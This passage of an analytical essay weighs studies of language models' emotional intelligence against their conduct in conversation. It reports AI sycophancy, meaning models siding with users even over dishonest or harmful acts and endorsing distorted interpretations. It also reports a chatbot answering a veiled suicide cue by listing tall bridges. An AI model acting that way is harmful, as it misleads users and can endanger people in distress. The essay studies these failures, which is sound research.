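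Without the two GECo sections, the models' average lead falls from about 25 points to 21. It falls further, to about 11, if the Sydney students' STEU average and the online volunteers' averages on GEMOK-Blends and the short STEM replace the original figures. This estimate is rough because the short STEM differs from the full test, but it is probably closer to the models' real advantage over a typical adult who is trying to answer correctly.

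The published effect sizes also have a problem. Schlegel and colleagues compared the groups using *t* tests, which assume that every score comes from a separate individual, but they entered the six models as 60 scores, ten from each. Ten runs of ChatGPT-4 are more like one person taking the test ten times than like ten people, so the study had at most six model test-takers, and the *t* tests overstate the amount of independent evidence.

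The runs also increased the effect sizes. An effect size divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores, and the models' scores varied so little that they made that spread smaller. The last column of the table divides by the human spread alone, which lowers every figure by roughly a tenth. A gap of 1.0 on GEMOK-Blends would put the average model ahead of about 84% of people, if human scores follow a bell curve. The 3.7 on the STEM is harder to take at face value because it depends on a standard deviation of 0.07 among the 112 students, half that of the later volunteers on the short form. Some of this difference arises because a shorter test gives noisier scores. The weighted scoring that researchers ordinarily use for the STEM may explain more of it, because it narrows the spread of scores.

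### Empathy without feeling

The functional view leaves open whether skill without feeling is enough for the person receiving the response. Schlegel and colleagues cite two commentaries that disagree about this. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (*In praise of empathic AI*, 2024) judge empathic machines by how their words make people feel. They argue that such machines could improve people's lives, partly because the machines can express empathy without the biases that make people favour some sufferers over others, but they also acknowledge serious risks. Anat Perry (*AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, 2023) argues that empathy matters to people partly because someone has chosen to spend effort on them. In her view, a machine's words can't carry that meaning, however well chosen, because the machine gives up nothing by replying.

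No score on the five tests could settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that models often produce the right words and still disagree about what the listener needs. Someone who wants help seeing a quarrel from the other side may not mind where the advice comes from, but someone who is grieving and wants company may mind a great deal, at least once they know they are talking to a machine. Schlegel and colleagues mostly side with Inzlicht, which seems reasonable for the uses they have in mind, such as advice and customer service.

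### How the authors describe the result

The paper mostly avoids anthropomorphism, which means attributing human mental states to a system because its output is humanlike. It usually describes the models' responses as "consistent with" accurate knowledge or reasoning, wording that characterizes the answers but not what produced them. Even its statement about cognitive empathy is qualified this way.

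The authors were less careful when they wrote for the public. In their blog post, they write that ChatGPT-4 "not only understands emotional concepts" but can apply them creatively. The University of Geneva's press release, dated the day after the paper appeared, quotes Mortillaro as saying that these AIs "not only understand emotions" but also know what emotionally intelligent behaviour involves. It also gives the models' average as 82% and says people took the same tests "in parallel", although their 56% average came from studies published years earlier.

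This is partly a matter of definition. On the functional view, a model understands relief if it reliably picks out the situations that cause it, and the blog post separates understanding what others feel from feeling it too. But most readers of a press release won't have that definition in mind, and are likely to assume that a system which understands emotions will also notice when they are upset and know when to stop giving advice, as a person who understood emotions usually would. Parks and colleagues warn that users who misjudge a system's emotional competence will trust it in situations it can't handle, including serious distress.

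## Whether test scores predict behaviour in conversation

A model answers each question on the five tests once, but someone comforting a distressed friend has to respond many times. The friend reacts to each reply, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the conversation. The objection is that a high test score is weak evidence of how well a model would handle such a conversation. Schlegel and colleagues partly accept this objection, naming their tidy vignettes as a limitation, but they also expect models to perform at their best "in every interaction".

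Live Science's *New study claims AI 'understands' emotion better than us* brought the objection to a wide audience in June 2025. Most of the people it quoted about the study worked in business, not emotion research. Wyatt Mayham, who founded an IT consultancy, compared the result to calling someone a great therapist because they did well on a BuzzFeed quiz. Taimur Ijlal, an information security expert, said the model had given "the statistically expected answer more often". Jason Hennessey, who runs a digital company, said AI does much worse at reading emotions from photographs when the lighting changes, which has little bearing on five text-only tests. None of the three offered data on conversations.

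Marcos Alves defended the study in the same article. His company, HAL-AI, makes Aílton, a WhatsApp assistant used by more than 6,000 Brazilian truck drivers. He agreed that vignettes simplify emotion, but said that "isolating the cognitive layer is useful" because it shows whether a model can spot emotional cues before real-life complications are added. This is a reasonable case for using the tests as an initial check, since a model that fails on clear stories is unlikely to do better on confused ones. Alves also said that Aílton identifies stress, anger or sadness with about 80% accuracy, some 20 points better than people. That figure comes from the product's own developer and covers recognising feelings, not responding to them.

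### Sycophancy

Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and Mark Ruffalo, who teaches psychiatry at the University of Central Florida, make a more specific objection in the Psychiatric Times commentary *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (2026). They accept that chatbots beat people on emotional intelligence tests, citing the earlier ChatGPT study by Elyoseph and colleagues rather than Schlegel's. But they object that chatbots still agree too readily with users (sycophancy).

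Frances and Ruffalo write that a skilled therapist validates a patient's emotion while gently questioning the meaning the patient attaches to it. If a man says his colleagues are plotting against him, a therapist can acknowledge that he is frightened without agreeing that there is a plot. Frances and Ruffalo say that chatbots often validate both the emotion and the meaning, which can reinforce paranoia, suicidal despair or disordered eating.

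One of Schlegel's tests supports counting a tendency to give way too often as a failure of emotional intelligence. In GECo Management, always accommodating the other person earns only 20%. The six models averaged 75%, so they could usually tell on the test when giving way was wrong. If chatbots give way too often in conversation, a lack of knowledge is probably not the main cause.

There is good evidence that language models give in to users too often. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues tested 11 leading models. According to Quartz (2026), the models sided with users 49% more often than people did, even when the user described something dishonest or harmful. The team's paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), also reports experiments in which people who received sycophantic replies about a conflict were less willing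 to take steps to repair it than people who received non-sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or discuss that person's point of view.

The participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. This is a problem for any study that measures a chatbot's emotional skill by asking people how much they liked its replies, because a chatbot may get higher ratings for the fault that Frances and Ruffalo describe.

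Frances and Ruffalo propose a test that would avoid this. Stand-ins for patients would present common clinical problems to chatbots and to human clinicians. Judges, ideally experienced psychotherapists, would rate the responses without knowing which came from a machine. The ratings would cover emotional understanding, validation, boundaries and reality testing (checking a patient's beliefs against the facts). A chatbot would pass only if it did at least as well as the clinicians, particularly at withholding validation when it should. The exchanges would have to be long, because Frances and Ruffalo think the important patterns emerge only over time.

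Frances and Ruffalo predict that current chatbots "would fail decisively", but do not report trying the test. In the closest existing experiment, a 2025 study in *PLOS Mental Health* that Quartz describes, 13 therapists and ChatGPT-4 responded to written couple-therapy scenarios. The 830 participants who rated the responses could not reliably tell which were ChatGPT's, and scored ChatGPT's higher for warmth and connection. But these raters were not a panel of psychotherapists, and they judged written answers instead of following a case over time. The prediction has not been tested on the point that matters most to Frances and Ruffalo, whether a chatbot will disagree with a patient when it should.

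### Maximal and typical performance

Sycophancy is directly relevant to Schlegel and colleagues' claim that AI systems "can reliably deliver maximal performance" in understanding and managing emotions, while people's typical performance often falls short of their best.

Models don't get tired, so the claim is right about one cause of the gap in people. But a model also has typical behaviour, which comes from its training. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and Cheng's experiments show that people give high ratings to replies that agree with them. A model can therefore pick the right answer on a test and still tell an angry user what they want to hear. It may do this consistently, and consistency is an advantage only if the usual response is good.

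Sycophancy can also have much the same effect as motivated inaccuracy in people. A chatbot that endorses a user's version of a quarrel has no relationship to protect, but the user still gets a comforting but inaccurate account of what the other person thinks.

Fang and colleagues found lower STEU scores after adding user profiles, which is further evidence that test scores do not carry over unchanged, though some of the drops were tiny. Most of the scores without a profile match a whole number of correct answers out of 33 items, which suggests that the models took the test once in that condition. One item in a single run is worth about three percentage points, so Llama 3.2 90B's drop of 20 points amounts to six or seven items. DeepSeek V3's drop of 0.7 points is less than a quarter of one item, although the paper marks both drops as significant.

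The same team also turned the STEM into requests for advice. For example, a question about what a nervous presenter should do became a message from a user nervous about a presentation. Three models chose among four possible actions for 81 invented users, who differed in gender, age, religion and ethnicity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices matched the expert ratings significantly less well for women and non-binary users than for men. A small Qwen model showed the opposite pattern.

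This version tests advising more directly than the original STEM, but it is still a single multiple-choice question. Advice that differs from the experts' choice is not always worse, since an older worker may have good reasons to handle a boss differently from a younger one. This version also compares advice given to different users, so it does not show whether a model's advice to a person is worse than its answers on the original test.

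One could test the maximal-performance claim directly by giving a model each STEM item twice, once as a test question and once as a chat with a user who already favours one of the worse options. If Schlegel and colleagues are right, the model should recommend the best action equally often in both. Cheng's results suggest it would do so less often in the chat.

Training can change this kind of behaviour. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 pairs of good and bad answers, where the good ones ignored irrelevant facts about the user. One model, Gemma 2 2B, improved from 53.3% to 63.7% on the STEU with user profiles. Before training, it scored 5.5 points higher for well-off users than for disadvantaged ones, but afterwards it scored 2.3 points higher for disadvantaged users. It also became somewhat worse at following instructions.

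### Inferring and judging feelings

The evidence is more favourable to the models when they only have to work out what someone feels. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos of people telling complex emotional stories from their own lives. They compared the models with 127 students, some of whom read the transcripts while others watched the videos. The models inferred the speakers' positive and negative emotions at least as accurately as the students, even though the students who watched the videos could also see faces and hear tones of voice.

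This finding answers part of the objection to Schlegel's study, because the stories came from real people instead of test developers. Anat Perry, a critic of AI empathy, co-wrote the paper, so the finding did not come from a team of enthusiasts. But the models only appraised the speakers' feelings and did not reply to anyone.

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, is less encouraging. It compared the emotion words that models predicted with the ones people had used to describe their own feelings. The models had difficulty matching people's words under a range of prompts, and some missed contextual cues even when their answers fitted established theories of emotion. The two studies are compatible, since a model can judge how good or bad someone feels without finding the word that person would choose. Answers that fit theory but miss context are also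 consistent with the worry that a high STEU score partly reflects knowledge of theory.

Models are also good at judging how people respond to others' feelings. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) compared how three experts, three models and a larger number of crowdworkers rated 200 text conversations in which one party shared a problem and the other offered support. The 21 questions covered such things as how far the supporter validated the other's emotions or gave unsolicited advice. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median agreement between pairs of experts was 0.58, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.60. The models were more reliable than the crowdworkers.

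Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the middle rating of the three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating and so easier to agree with. The 0.60 therefore does not mean that Gemini was better than an expert. Some questions were hard for everyone. The experts agreed poorly on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experience (0.29), though they agreed well on whether it contained practical advice (0.77).

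Most of the conversations were short. Two of the four collections they came from had a median of two turns, a message and a reply. The collection with the longest conversations had a median of 13 turns, but in those conversations the partner with the problem was not human. The study therefore tests the judging of mostly brief exchanges. Its questions cover how much a supporter validated someone, but not whether the validation was wise.

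A model that can judge replies this well could help developers find bad ones before the public sees them, which is one of the uses Kumar and colleagues have in mind. But the model might still write bad replies itself. For example, it can recognise unsolicited advice in someone else's message and still give unsolicited advice in its own.

### Writing replies

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested both skills in the same nine models. One part of its test, FACET, has fixed answers. In this part, models identify and predict emotions, choose suitable responses to social dilemmas and rate the severity of a crisis. In the other part, they write replies to people who describe a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of these replies, and the results produced a ranking like those used in chess.

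| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Rank for replies, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Rank for replies, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 3 | 57.4% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 9 | 53.8% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 7 | 53.4% | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% | 8 | 47.1% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% | 4 | 44.0% | 2 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 1 | 49.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 2 | 46.9% | 1 |
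| Qwen3 235B | 47.1% | 6 | 39.8% | 9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% | 5 | 43.7% | 3 |

Across the nine models, the published averages for accuracy and reply quality correlate at about -0.25 in Chinese and -0.08 in English. I see no sign in these figures that models with higher test scores write better replies, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. This evidence comes closest to a direct test of whether scores like Schlegel's predict behaviour.

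The ranking depends on the scoring criteria, however. GPT-5 came eighth in English mainly because its replies seemed unnatural and did not match the user's tone, but it came second on helping users regulate their emotions, the skill closest to those tested by the STEM and GECo. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* describes GPT-5 as quick to offer lists of possible solutions, and the scoring also penalised long replies. The judge, Gemini, was one of the nine models ranked, although the researchers hid the models' names and had checked candidate judges against the ratings of professional counsellors. Gemini ranked third and seventh, which doesn't suggest that it favoured itself much.

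A model can rank highly on FACET and still be sycophantic. In one Chinese scenario, a woman has prepared an anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift. Doubao, which ranked first for empathetic understanding in Chinese, told her that he "somehow forgot your most important day". GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings and moved on to ways of talking to him. The researchers preferred Doubao's reply, and many people in her position would too. Frances and Ruffalo might prefer GPT-5's, because Doubao endorsed her interpretation of her husband's behaviour as well as validating her hurt.

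A model that can rate the severity of a crisis in a test may also miss one in conversation. On FACET's crisis questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right one of five severity levels for 72% of the English cases, and most models tended to overestimate the danger when the signals conflicted. A Stanford team led by Jared Moore sent chatbots messages that hinted at suicide, and Quartz reports that the responses were appropriate only about 80% of the time. One message mentioned losing a job and then asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 meters, and the chatbot listed some. The percentages are not comparable because the two studies tested different tasks. A model taking FACET is told that it is assessing a crisis, but a chatbot asked about bridges has to notice the crisis itself.

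Studies in which people preferred AI replies to human ones have a similar limitation. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues as evidence that models can express empathic concern. Health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions with answers that physicians had posted on Reddit. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. The median physician answer was 52 words long and the median ChatGPT answer was 211, so some of the difference in ratings may be because the physicians were busy volunteers with little time to write.

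Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, examines this group of experiments in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (published online in March 2026). He writes that models and people responded to short emotional passages, and that third parties, not the people in distress, judged the responses. If he is right, the experiments don't support claims that AI is better at empathy than people.

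Thornton attributes the preference for AI replies to the "wisdom of the crowd". When many people guess a cow's weight, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average is better than most individual guesses. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he says that a model similarly combines what countless people have written to comfort one another into "a synthesis of human empathy", which smooths out individual clumsiness.

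The same explanation could apply to Schlegel's results, and it makes Ijlal's remark about the statistically expected answer more precise. The 56% is an average of individual scores. If researchers scored the most popular human answer to each item, the crowd might do far better than its average member, and perhaps as well as the models. The original developers' item-level data would be enough to check this. If so, the models' answers would be no less correct, but the comparison would be between one person and the pooled knowledge of many.

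### Longer exchanges and other cultures

Evidence from live exchanges is scarcer. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised studies with 492 participants. They used a text version of the Fast Friends procedure, in which two partners answer increasingly personal questions. In the emotionally engaging exchanges, participants felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

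Unlike the multiple-choice studies, this one tests interaction over several turns, but it measures closeness rather than whether the AI handled distress well. A user who feels close to a chatbot may also be less likely to question it when it agrees too readily.

Schlegel said in Medical Xpress' *Large language models excel at creating and solving emotional intelligence tests* (June 2025) that her group next planned to test models in "less structured, real-life emotional conversations" and to explore how sensitive their reasoning is to culture. The group had apparently published neither study by early December 2026.

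Other researchers have begun testing models across cultures. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) tested six models on data from 15 countries and found that performance varied with the emotion and the culture. The country of the person feeling the emotion mattered more than the country of the person interpreting it. Dai and co-authors (2026) built a set of 10,962 examples in seven languages, chosen because cultures attach different emotions to them. The 17 models they tested had considerable difficulty with these examples.

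Both studies concern recognising emotions, so they don't show how well models comfort or advise people in different cultures. FACET suggests that language alone can greatly affect recognition. GPT-5 identified 58% of hidden emotions in Chinese dialogues but only 32% in the English versions. The researchers checked their translations, but they chose the list of 62 possible emotions partly for its relevance to Chinese, so some English labels may have fitted the dialogues less well.
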